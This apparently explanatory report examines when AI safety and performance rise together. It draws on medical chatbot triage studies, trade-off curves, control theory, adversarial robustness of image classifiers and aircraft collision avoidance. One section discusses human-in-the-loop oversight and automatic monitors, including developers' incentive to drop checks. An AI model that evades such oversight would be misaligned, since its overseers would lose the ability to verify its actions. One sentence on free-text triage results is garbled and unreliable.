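# When Safety and Performance Coincide in Technical and Socio-Technical AI Systems

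## Safety, performance and the ways they can rise together

Safety and performance are separate qualities of a machine, and a design change can improve one while worsening the other, or improve both. Slowing a robot arm whenever a person comes near makes injuries less likely but lengthens the job. Fitting the same arm with a sensor that locates people more precisely can make it both safer and faster. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems show both patterns. Researchers disagree about which is more common and why, and about whether a gain measured in the machine lasts once people and organisations use it.

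### The basic terms

Safety means that using a system in its setting does not cause unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's guidance on AI risk, similarly says that a system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. Almost no useful machine is completely safe, so engineers work towards an acceptable level of risk.

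Performance is how well a system does the task it exists for, including its accuracy, speed and capability. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines it as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose", and the intended purpose is whatever the provider declares. The definition therefore doesn't cover how well a product works when people use it for something else. Efficiency is the part of performance that measures output relative to the time, money, labour or computing used.

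Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough. The justification is often set out in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Assurance is distinct from making the system safe. A year of testing, for example, costs money even if it leaves the design unchanged.

A health chatbot can be reliable but unsafe, so the two terms need to be kept separate. NIST adopts a standard that defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Suppose a chatbot always gives sound advice about fluids and bland food when someone says they are vomiting and suspect food poisoning. If that person takes insulin for diabetes and has skipped an injection, the vomiting may signal diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency, and advice to rest at home is dangerous.

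In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) ran this case and three others through three commercial language models in July 2026. In the vomiting case, all three models began by recommending home care, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medicines. Across the four cases, 9 of 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The danger lay in what the replies left out. Some early advice is reasonable, and the models did correct a risky plan in 8 of the 9 conversations where the patient stated one.

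Conversely, a safe system can have unreliable parts. The textbook chapter *Safety* borrows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, it does so at higher pressure and causes more damage. A valve that releases gas early makes even a thin-walled tank safe.

A chatbot can also be safe but useless. If it sends every user to the emergency department, it never misses an emergency, but it gives the same advice whatever the symptoms. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* raises this rule as a baseline for its test, in which 25 of 50 written cases needed immediate emergency care, so the rule would be right half the time. Among ordinary users, most of whom have nothing urgent, it would nearly always be wrong.

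Real products can be both too cautious and not cautious enough. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 variants. The tool advised less urgent care than needed (under-triage) in 51.6% of its responses to emergencies, and more urgent care than needed in 64.8% of its responses to non-urgent cases. The emergency figure is uncertain because it rests on four written cases, and asthma accounted for most of the errors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the basic version of those four cases and found under-triage in 8 of 48 responses. The rate rose to 50% when the models answered in free text, but every free-text response counted as under-triage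 advised seeing a doctor the same day.

A less noticed result from Ramaswamy and colleagues bears more directly on how safety relates to performance. Adding laboratory values and vital signs to the cases raised the tool's overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9% and cut over-triage of non-urgent cases from 95.3% to 34.4%. But it did not reduce under-triage of emergencies, the error most likely to kill someone. That rate went from 46.9% to 56.2%, a difference small enough to be chance.

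### Two boundaries around one chatbot

A technical system is the machine and its software alone. Any people in it are represented by a model of their behaviour, such as a simulated patient. A socio-technical system is the machine together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives that shape its use. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, advises designers to include within the system's boundary the conditions that lead to accidents and that they have some control over.

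The choice of boundary can reverse a finding. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same chatbots with both a narrow and a wide boundary. For the narrow boundary, they gave three 2024 models the full text of ten medical scenarios. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, in 56.3%.

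In the test of the wider boundary, 1,298 adults in the UK worked through the scenarios. Some used one of the models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Participants using a model named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and named relevant conditions more often.

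The transcripts show that the loss occurred at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their score when they had the whole scenario, in part because users left out information. The opening message was incomplete in 16 of 30 sampled conversations. Second, the models offered 2.21 possible conditions on average, about a third of them correct, and users were poor at picking the right ones.

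Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. Simulating users with a model still tests only a technical system. The chatbots in this experiment are now old, and newer ones may do better with real users, though the transcripts that Hua and colleagues collected suggest that chatbots still often give advice before asking questions.

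*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI system" only for the whole deployed arrangement, and so would not speak of safety inside the narrow boundary at all. It classes benchmark scores as properties of components, necessary but not enough to establish safety, because accidents happen even when every component works to its specification. That is a fair point about terminology, but the narrow boundary is still useful because many published measurements stop there, and comparing it with the wider one shows how much of a gain remains in use.

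### The trade-off curve

A hypothetical warehouse alarm, with invented figures, illustrates the arithmetic of trade-offs. The alarm warns of collisions between forklift trucks and pedestrians. Out of 10,000 encounters, 100 are dangerous. The warehouse owns detector A and could buy detector B. Detector A has an adjustable threshold, which is the strength of evidence it needs before it sounds.

| Detector | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
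|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lenient threshold | 95 | 5 | 900 | 9.5% |
| A, stricter threshold | 80 | 20 | 200 | 28.6% |
| B | 97 | 3 | 150 | 39.3% |

Making A stricter removes 700 false alarms but misses 15 more dangers, so the lenient setting gives about 47 more false alarms for each extra danger it catches. A manager should choose the lenient setting only if they think one missed danger is worse than 47 needless stops, a judgement that cannot be made from the detector's figures alone. Replacing A with B requires no such judgement, because B catches more dangers and gives fewer false alarms than either setting of A.

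The trade-off curve, which economists call the Pareto frontier, is the set of best combinations of safety and performance that a given technology allows. Adjusting the threshold of a well-built A moves the warehouse along A's curve, from an alarm that never sounds to one that sounds at every encounter, like the chatbot that sends everybody to hospital. Buying B moves the warehouse to a higher curve, but B has a threshold too, so adjusting it to catch 99 dangers instead of 97 would again reduce performance. The table also leaves out price. If B costs far more than A, the warehouse has gained safety and accuracy but may have lost efficiency.

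Widening the boundary to include workers' responses can change the ranking. Suppose that workers heed every alarm at the stricter setting, but heed only four in five at the lenient one after weeks in which nine alarms in ten were false. The lenient setting then prevents 76 accidents, compared with 80 at the stricter one.

Published figures on medical triage tools also cover both kinds of error. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* includes one tool with 17.2% under-triage and 29% over-triage, and another with 11% under-triage and 8% over-triage. The second tool looks better on both measures, as B does, but the tools were evaluated in separate studies, and the review notes that definitions of under-triage varied.

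### Four things that pass for coincidence

In the rest of this report, a coincidence is a change that raises both safety and performance, relative to a stated baseline and within a stated system boundary. People describe four different situations this way.

In some cases the harmful event is also a failure of the task. When a taxi crashes and injures someone, it also fails to deliver its passenger, so preventing the crash improves both safety and performance. The overlap is limited to the crash itself, so a precaution against crashes can still reduce performance in other ways. A taxi that waits a full minute at every junction may crash less often, but it will arrive late.

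In other cases the old design was wasteful and lay below the curve, so people could improve it without new technology. Hua and colleagues came close to showing this. They gave the same three models a short instruction to ask the questions most likely to change the urgency, challenge unsafe plans, recommend a level of care and write a summary for a clinician. First replies with premature advice fell from 9 of 12 to none, and conversations containing a structured summary rose from none to 10 of 12. The evidence is thin because the study used only four cases. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medicines at the outset. The study also did not test whether real patients would stay to answer the questions. Gains of this sort end once the waste is removed.

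New technology can move the curve itself, as detector B does. A sharper sensor may let a robot keep a smaller safety margin (the distance, time or capacity that designers reserve for error and surprise) without adding risk to the people around it.

In the remaining situation, the burden has moved to someone outside the boundary. A fallback is the simpler behaviour a system adopts when it cannot be trusted to continue normally. Health chatbots can fall back on recommending a professional. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested 41 models on mental-health questions and found that they did this in 95% of replies to patients and caregivers and 66% of replies to clinicians. This is often good advice, but a clinic, not the chatbot's maker, has to provide the appointment. A maker who tunes the product to recommend more visits will record fewer missed emergencies and no loss of speed, while patients wait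 longer to be seen at the clinic.

Bean and colleagues warned that developers may have an incentive to build risk-averse chatbots and that health services could face a wave of needless requests, though they found no significant increase in how urgent their own participants judged their cases to be. Shifting this burden to health services may be worthwhile, since a wasted appointment does far less harm than a missed emergency, but it would still be a trade-off that leaves someone worse off.

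Shared failures, removed waste and new technology therefore yield real gains. A shifted cost does not.

### Three views and four questions

There are three competing views of when safety and performance rise together. The first is that safety reduces performance because every check and safety margin uses resources, so both can improve only while there is waste to remove. The second is that better design improves both, because much of the apparent trade-off comes from crude sensors and poor understanding. The third is that people and organisations determine the outcome, whatever the machine can do on its own.

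A person could hold the first view about today's technology and the second about the next decade's, but the two views differ on four questions.

One question is whether safety reduces performance because we don't know enough or because there is a real limit. A wide safety margin may allow for something nobody has measured yet, or it may reflect the distance a heavy vehicle needs to stop. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence for language models as mixed and leaves the question open.

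Safe behaviour may itself be a capability. If spotting a hidden emergency is part of medical skill, a more skilful medical chatbot is safer. There may then be little or no "alignment tax", which is the performance, time or money lost by making an AI system behave as intended. Kroll and colleagues object that much current work confuses safety with improved functionality. Anwar and colleagues add that skill can also enable harm, since a model proficient in biology might help someone build a weapon.

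Gains may also fail to carry over to actual use, as Bean and colleagues found in their experiment with chatbots from 2024.

The last question is whether anyone can demonstrate the gains with a practical amount of testing. In the hypothetical warehouse, B raises 150 false alarms against 900 for the lenient setting of A, a difference that would be obvious within days. B also catches two more dangers in 10,000 encounters, but chance could easily produce a difference that small.

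## The view that safety has to be paid for in performance

The view that safety reduces performance is best supported in control engineering, the design of devices such as autopilots and thermostats that hold a machine close to a target. Control engineers can prove that some combinations of safety and performance are impossible. Machine-learning researchers have looked for similar limits in image classifiers, with less conclusive results. Others who hold this view argue that the lasting burden is finding out whether a system is safe.

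### Guarding a controller against the worst case

An example with invented figures illustrates how robustness can reduce performance. A drone measures its height error once a second and commands a correction. It normally moves as far as commanded, but depending on its load and battery it may move anywhere from half to twice as far. If it commands a correction equal to the whole error, it normally reaches the right height in one step. In the worst case, it moves twice as far, ends up equally far off on the other side, and keeps bouncing up and down.

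Commanding 80% of the error protects best against the worst case. The error then shrinks by at least 40% every second, however the drone responds. In normal conditions, though, a fifth of the error remains after one second, instead of none, as before. The designer gives up some everyday performance to guard against a condition that may rarely occur.

*Example of Exact Trade-Offs in Linear Controller Design* (Barratt and Boyd, 1989) treats such conflicts as part of any engineering design. For linear controllers, whose output grows in proportion to their input, the competing aims include fast response, robustness and sparing use of the motors. Formulas for the exact trade-off existed only for a few special cases. *Linear Controller Design* (Boyd, Barratt and Norman, 1990) then set out a numerical method for determining whether any linear controller can meet a given set of requirements, so an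 engineer can compute the trade-off curve for a particular machine before building anything.

The drone loses performance only because its designer doesn't know how it will respond to commands. If it could measure its response, it could adjust each command and reach the right height in one step every time.

### Bode's integral

Better knowledge would not remove a limit that the engineer Hendrik Bode described in 1945. A feedback controller measures how far a machine is from its target and acts on the difference. Disturbances such as gusts of wind push the machine off target, some slowly and some rapidly. Let |S(ω)| be the factor by which feedback scales a disturbance of frequency ω. A value of 0.1 means that feedback removes nine-tenths of the disturbance, and a value of 2 means that feedback doubles it. Bode's result is that

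∫₀^∞ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0

The formula applies to a stable feedback loop whose parts respond linearly and do not change over time. The machine and controller must also not be unstable before the engineer connects the feedback, and the loop's response must fade quickly enough at high frequencies (its transfer function must have at least two more poles than zeros).

The logarithm is negative where feedback suppresses a disturbance and positive where feedback amplifies it. A total of zero means that suppression at some frequencies comes with equal amplification at others, measured on this logarithmic scale. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it in another. If the machine is unstable without feedback, like a rocket balancing on its thrust, the total is greater than zero and amplification must outweigh suppression. The faster it would topple,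 the larger the excess.

Suppose an engineer wants to cut slow disturbances, those between 0 and 1 radian per second, to a tenth of their size. This contributes ln 0.1, or about −2.3, to the integral. If the engineer can spread the matching amplification evenly over a band 10 radians per second wide, disturbances in that band grow by 26%. If the usable band is 2 radians per second wide, they grow by a factor of 3.2.

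The narrower band also reduces safety by bringing the machine closer to instability. The peak of |S| determines how wrong the engineer's model can be before the machine might go out of control. The loop is guaranteed to stay stable at up to nearly five times the strength the engineer expected with the wide band, but only up to about 1.5 times with the narrow band.

The usable band depends on how fast the sensors and motors respond, so better hardware can make the tradeoff small, though it can't eliminate it. But when Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy, engineers at NASA and the Orbital Sciences Corporation, applied the integral to satellite pointing systems, they found a "very strong tradeoff" in how well these can reject disturbances. The integral doesn't cover every controller. For example, one that detects a gust before it arrives can do better than feedback alone.

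### A theorem about robust classifiers

Machine learning has no general law that safety must reduce performance, but *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that such a trade-off exists for a simple type of data. The paper studies adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier fail. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly after an attacker has altered each input within a set limit.

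Every example in the data belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1, with equal probability. One strong feature equals the correct class with probability p, say 95%, and the opposite class otherwise. Each of the many weak features is random noise with a typical size of 1, plus a tiny shift η towards the correct class.

A single weak feature is almost useless, but the weak features together predict the class better than the strong one does. With 10,000 weak features and a shift of 0.03, their average indicates the correct class more than 99% of the time. A classifier built for ordinary accuracy will therefore rely on them.

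Now an attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 here. That is far too little to turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it is enough to reverse each weak feature's shift, from η towards the correct class to η towards the wrong one. The weak features then look exactly as they would if the example belonged to the other class, so a classifier that uses only their average is right less than 1% of the time.

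The theorem covers every possible classifier. If its ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

δp / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 1%, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary data can be right at most 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 19% of the time under attack.

The reason is that some inputs look the same with and without an attack but need opposite answers. In ordinary data, the strong feature conflicts with the weak ones in 5% of cases, and the weak ones are right. Under attack, they conflict in 95% of cases, and the strong feature is right. To keep its errors on ordinary data to 1%, a classifier can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of conflicts. The same limit applies under attack, so there it is right in at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19% of all cases. In the remaining 5% of attacked cases, every feature indicates the wrong class. Choosing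 the opposite class whenever all the features agree would cause far more errors on ordinary data than it would prevent under attack.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Each percentage point of ordinary accuracy above 95% lowers the maximum possible robust accuracy by 19 points. More training data would not raise this limit, because it applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of how the data are generated.

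Tsipras and colleagues also trained real networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network correctly classified 92.2% of unaltered images and 0% of images altered to mislead it. Adversarial training, which trains a network on such altered images, raised accuracy on them to 41.9% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 79.6%.

But they also found that, on handwritten digits under a weak attack, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 29% to 95% with no loss of ordinary accuracy. When training data were scarce, it even improved ordinary accuracy.

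### Why real images may escape the theorem

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that the classes in real image collections do not overlap as they do in the theorem. They measured the distance between the closest images from different classes in four standard collections, defining distance as the largest difference in any one pixel. In CIFAR-10, the closest such pair of training images was 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, while attackers in standard experiments may change each pixel by only 0.031. In photographs of house numbers, where the same limit applies, the distance was 0.094 with three faulty examples removed.

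They then proved that such gaps make a perfect classifier possible. If all classes are at least 2r apart, an image that an attacker has moved by less than r remains closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that picks the nearest class is therefore right on every image, attacked or not. The theorem by Tsipras and colleagues does not apply because the noise in their weak features has no upper limit and the classes overlap.

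The proof shows that a perfect classifier exists, but not how to train one. Picking the nearest class requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, but Yang and colleagues could measure only the images in the datasets. Their robust networks still lost about nine percentage points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10.

They blamed the training methods, and one experiment supports this explanation. When they added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to one of the best robust methods, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 48.6% to 52.3% and ordinary accuracy barely changed. Both measures improved on the house numbers, so the earlier networks had evidently been below the trade-off curve.

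### The state of the question in 2026

In practice, robust image classifiers are still less accurate than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design and found average accuracy losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the images and the type of attack. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points, and one of those comparisons used a related design because no figure existed for the exact one. The gap has been shrinking on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where robust models trailed the best ordinary model by an average of 25 points in 2019 and under 14 in 2024, the year of the newest models in the comparison.

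Better methods account for some of the progress. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that using weaker attacks in training for images a network could barely classify hardly affected robustness and could improve ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their full method gave one network 83.7% ordinary accuracy and 47.9% robust accuracy, compared with 82.9% and 46.7% under basic adversarial training. But Bunzel reports 93.0% ordinary accuracy for the same design without adversarial training, so most of the loss in ordinary accuracy remains. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

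Robustness also takes computing power. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) note that the usual way of training for robustness takes about nine times as much computation per step. They trained a network to 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% as networks and datasets grew. Reaching human performance this way would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips of the time.

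People also scored about 90% in their small study, because some attacked images no longer looked like what their labels described. The remaining 10% gap therefore comes from a fault in the test, and no classifier should be expected to close it. The finding also slightly weakens the reply by Yang and colleagues, because two collected images may be far apart even though a small change to one of them makes its class doubtful.

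The newest theory supports the view that safety can require only a small loss of performance. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, studied classifiers flexible enough to draw any boundary between two classes. They found that small attacks require only small adjustments to the boundary. If an attacker can move an input by at most ε, the best robust boundary lies within a constant times √ε of the best ordinary boundary, or within a constant times ε if the ordinary boundary is smooth.

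The theorem concerns the distance between boundaries, not the number of extra errors. With finite data, the number of examples its guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of features, and even a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features. The theorem is compatible with the earlier one by Tsipras and colleagues because it assumes that the data vary continuously, whereas the strong feature in the earlier theorem takes only two values. Morris and colleagues describe the earlier result as one about linear classifiers, but its proof covers any classifier.

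Another way to reduce the performance loss is to relax the safety requirement. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes classifiers that withstand most small changes to an input rather than all, and reports a milder trade-off in both theory and practice. This may be enough against random faults, but a determined attacker will look for the few changes that still fool the classifier.

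For image classifiers, then, the cost has persisted for years, but nobody has proved that it must.

### Deciding accurately and deciding fast

Cooper and Levy (2022) argue in *Fast or Accurate?* that driverless cars face a different conflict, between the accuracy of a decision and its speed. A car's cameras, radar and laser sensors work as separate computers. One camera may detect a pedestrian before another does, and resolving the disagreement takes time. Other networked systems involve the same choice. A cash machine takes time to confirm a balance, while a social network shows comments immediately, sometimes in the wrong order.

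How long a car should take to identify an object depends on where it is. On an empty country road, the car can take time to work out whether a distant shape is a person. In a busy city, an extra half-second could be catastrophic, since a car at 30 miles an hour covers nearly 7 metres in that time. Cooper and Levy therefore compare the trade-off to "a movable dial". Adding sensors, or messages from other cars, gives the car more information but also more conflicts between sources to resolve.

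Acting too hastily or too late can cause a crash, so the choice is initially between two dangers. It becomes a choice between safety and performance when a car drives more slowly to gain time for checking. A faster processor would ease the tradeoff by allowing more checking in the same time, but designers would still have to decide when the car should stop checking and act. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel makes a similar claim about people, who must trade thoroughness against efficiency. Cooper and Levy do not specify the right balance for any particular case, so their argument establishes that a choice exists but not how much performance must be given up for safety.

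### The cost of knowing that a system is safe

In a short talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) argues that many of the lasting trade-offs between safety and performance concern assurance. He gives the example of keeping a person in the loop, so that the machine cannot act on important matters without human judgement. A machine may decide in milliseconds, whereas people in an organisation may take weeks to discuss results and agree on what to do, and faster processors would widen that gap.

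The faster an AI system works, the greater the proportional delay from having a person check its actions. Suppose a system carries out 1,000 actions, each taking one second, and a person spends a minute checking each. The work takes about 17 hours instead of 17 minutes, or 61 times as long. If a new version acts ten times as fast but each check still takes a minute, the work takes about 600 times as long as it would without checking. A developer competing with others then has a much stronger reason to stop checking.

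Krueger uses this point against a common objection to pausing AI development, that computing hardware would accumulate during a pause and cause a sudden jump in capability afterwards. Krueger expects a far larger jump whenever developers take people out of the loop.

For the same reason, Krueger is not persuaded by appeals to a negative alignment tax, in which safety training makes a model more capable. Such gains concern the model's behavior and do not show whether anyone has good grounds to trust it. Even if a model became both safer and more useful, its developer might still have to pay people to check its decisions, because nobody could distinguish it from a model that only appeared safe.

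The argument is most persuasive for checks that people must repeat with every decision, since developers can spread the cost of one-off testing over millions of uses. But developers can reduce repeated checks too. If an automatic monitor sent only 10 of the 1,000 actions to a person, checking would take ten minutes, although someone would first have to show that the monitor missed very little.

Keeping a person in the loop also does not always add safety. Cooper and Levy cite US government research in which drivers took an average of 17 seconds to regain full control from a partly automated car. At 60 miles an hour, the car would travel more than a quarter of a mile in that time.

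### What researchers did not know about language models

In 2024, Anwar and colleagues treated trade-offs between safety and performance as an unsolved research problem. They cited Barratt and Boyd as evidence that even simple controllers have such trade-offs, and noted that the trade-offs had long been a problem in image classifiers. They could not say how large the trade-offs were in language models or what caused them.

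Measurement was one obstacle. Developers mostly judged safety by whether people found a model's replies harmful, which is a poor test for an agent that takes actions. They often ranked models by asking people which of two replies they preferred, which can be unreliable when models are closely matched. Without good measures of safety, nobody can draw a curve of the trade-off between safety and performance or tell whether a model lies on it.

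Anwar and colleagues also asked which controls developers could use to trade performance for safety. A developer might limit what a model knows, can sense or can act on. Telling an agent how to do a task, rather than just the goal, would rule out unpleasant surprises but also inventive solutions. They asked whether a model could excel in some fields without knowing about dangerous ones, or whether removing knowledge would weaken it more generally. They expected the answers to depend on the setting, since a model that assists doctors may involve different trade-offs from one that answers patients' questions.

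### What the view concedes and what would count against it

People who hold this view can accept that removing waste, as dropout did, or using faster sensors and motors improves both safety and performance. They claim only that any further gain in safety reduces performance.

In this form the view is hard to refute, because its holders can attribute any improvement in both safety and performance to previously unnoticed waste. Control engineers avoid this problem by computing the trade-off curve in advance. Researchers cannot yet do this for a language model or a driverless car, so claims that a particular system has reached its limit deserve some suspicion.

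An image classifier would count against the view if it resisted strong attacks and, on several collections of unaltered images, performed as well as an ordinary classifier with the same design and training data. The two small exceptions that Bunzel found fall well short of this. The strongest evidence against Krueger would be that checking each decision takes fewer resources as machines become faster and more capable, while people's confidence in them remains equally well justified. Bode's integral is proven, so the only question for a particular machine is whether the loss of performance is large enough to matter.

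## The view that better design improves both, and the case of aircraft collision avoidance

Engineers who think that better design improves both safety and performance make two main claims. The first is that safety conflicts with performance mostly when designers add it late, after settling a machine's main features. Nancy Leveson, whose gas tank example appeared earlier, argues for this claim. The second is that needless safety interventions are dangerous and also reduce performance, so a system that identifies danger more accurately can intervene less and still protect people better. The strongest technical evidence for this claim comes from ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision.

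### Designing safety in from the start

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, calls it a myth that safety conflicts with an organisation's other goals. She explains the myth mainly by timing. She cites an estimate that designers make 70–80% of the decisions most critical to safety while still developing the basic concept. But most safety analysis methods need a detailed design, so safety engineers deliver their findings after major changes have become too expensive.

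Until then, designers may know only that a part could contribute to an accident, and perhaps have a score for how critical it is. They respond by adding backup components and safety margins without knowing whether these address the hazard. The product then costs more to build and maintain, and may be no safer. Leveson argues that a safer design would cost less if designers had the right information at the start, because they would avoid rework and unnecessary protection.

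One of her examples is the power press, which shapes metal with a heavy ram. The US workplace safety regulator once tried to ban presses that required workers to put their hands under the ram, but dropped the idea after manufacturers protested and preliminary studies predicted lower output. One manufacturer later made the change anyway, expecting to lose production. Its output rose by 5 to 15%, even though each machine cycle took longer. The case shows that people can wrongly predict a loss, but we can't tell how often they do from one manufacturer that chose to make the change.

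Leveson also overstates her case when she calls the belief in a conflict "totally wrong". She describes short-term conflicts herself. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, for example, safety work was delaying launches, which gave NASA a reason to make that work a lower priority. She advises companies to write down the values they will apply in trade-off decisions, but they would not need to if safety never conflicted with other goals. Bode's integral also limits a controller no matter how early its designer considers safety. Her argument is more convincing as an explanation of why adding safety late is expensive.

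Her main worked example of designing safety into a system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners must carry. In *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of the same book, she recalls that she and her students helped the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) specify the requirements for TCAS. TCAS was therefore carefully engineered, and any replacement would have to improve on decades of work.

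### The hand-written rules of TCAS

TCAS is a last defence when controllers and pilots have failed to keep aircraft apart. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out their distance and altitude. A traffic advisory prompts the pilots to look for another aircraft. A resolution advisory instructs them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

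*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes the rules TCAS uses for resolution advisories. TCAS first estimates the time to closest approach, called tau, by dividing the distance between the aircraft by their closing speed. Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have a tau of 30 seconds. TCAS issues an advisory if tau falls below a threshold and the predicted vertical separation is too small. To choose the advisory, it compares climbing with descending, assuming that the pilots take five seconds to respond, and picks the mildest instruction that gives enough separation.

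Engineers had to add rules for cases that this calculation handles badly. When two aircraft fly almost side by side, for example, they may approach each other so slowly that tau stays large until they are dangerously close. TCAS therefore uses a second version of tau, which reaches zero at a set distance instead of at the point of collision.

A more basic weakness is that TCAS predicts each aircraft's path as a straight line. Suppose an airliner is flying level while another aircraft climbs towards it at 3,000 feet per minute from 1,250 feet below. The climbing pilots intend to level off in five seconds, leaving a safe gap of 1,000 feet. But TCAS assumes the climb will continue, which would bring their aircraft to the airliner's altitude in 25 seconds, so it may instruct the airliner's crew to climb.

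Straight-line prediction can also miss a danger when an aircraft changes course. Designers can compensate by enlarging the zone that counts as a conflict, but Kochenderfer and colleagues note that this produces more alerts. Rosenkrans (2014) reports in *ACAS X* that more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur when the aircraft are safely and intentionally separated.

The rules are also hard to change. In 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had instructed the airliner's crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend, but the airliner's crew followed a controller's instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended. TCAS did not change its instructions even though one crew was not complying. According to Aerospace America's *Examining the aerospace industry's next-generation software*, it took nearly 15 years to prove that a correction was safe and win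 regulators' approval, partly because changing one rule can have unexpected effects on others.

### Why needless alerts are dangerous

Rosenkrans reported that Michael Castle, an engineer working for the FAA, told a 2014 aviation safety forum in Brussels that a system that alerted pilots all the time would in theory be "perfectly safe". Such a system would resemble a chatbot that tells every user to go to hospital.

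An instruction to climb or descend can take an aircraft away from the altitude its controller assigned, and sometimes towards other traffic. It can also turn a safe pass into a near-collision. Engineers call a near-collision induced if it would not have happened without the warning system, and unresolved if it would have happened anyway and the system failed to prevent it. Confusing alerts are also dangerous, because pilots who distrust an instruction may hesitate to follow it.

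An alert can therefore induce a near-collision as well as use extra time and fuel. A new system that identified real dangers more accurately could reduce both disruption and induced near-collisions.

### Pricing collisions and alerts together

The FAA began formal research on ACAS X in 2009. Its engineers describe how aircraft and pilots behave and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer then works out the best action in every situation, without the engineers writing rules for when to alert.

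The description is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions under uncertainty. It consists of:

- a set of states, each describing a possible situation
- the actions available in each state
- the probability that each action will lead from one state to another
- the cost of each state and action

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. In ACAS X, a state consists of the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and any alert already in force.

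Kochenderfer and colleagues used a simple formula for the cost of an encounter:

cost = C + λA

C is 1 if a near-collision occurs, A is 1 if the system alerts, and each is 0 otherwise. The weight λ measures how bad an alert is relative to a near-collision. If λ is 0.01, one near-collision is as bad as 100 alerts, so an alert is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a near-collision by more than one percentage point.

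The best action also depends on what the system could do later. Let J(s) be the lowest expected future cost from state s. Then

J(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that doing so leads to state s′ a second later. The sum covers all possible next states. The computer uses a technique called dynamic programming. It starts at the moment of closest approach, when the outcome is known, and works backwards one second at a time, calculating each set of costs from the set it has just calculated.

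An example with invented figures shows why later options matter. Suppose there is a 3% chance of a near-collision with another aircraft if nobody acts, and an alert now would reduce it to 0.5%. If the system waits five seconds, the danger will disappear in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth, the system can still alert the pilots, but they will have less time to respond, and the chance of a near-collision will be 8%.

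| Policy | Chance of near-collision | Chance of an alert | Expected cost if λ = 0.01 | Expected cost if λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 3% | 0% | 0.0300 | 0.0300 |
| Alert now | 0.5% | 100% | 0.0150 | 0.0060 |
| Wait, then alert if necessary | 0.8% | 10% | 0.0090 | 0.0081 |

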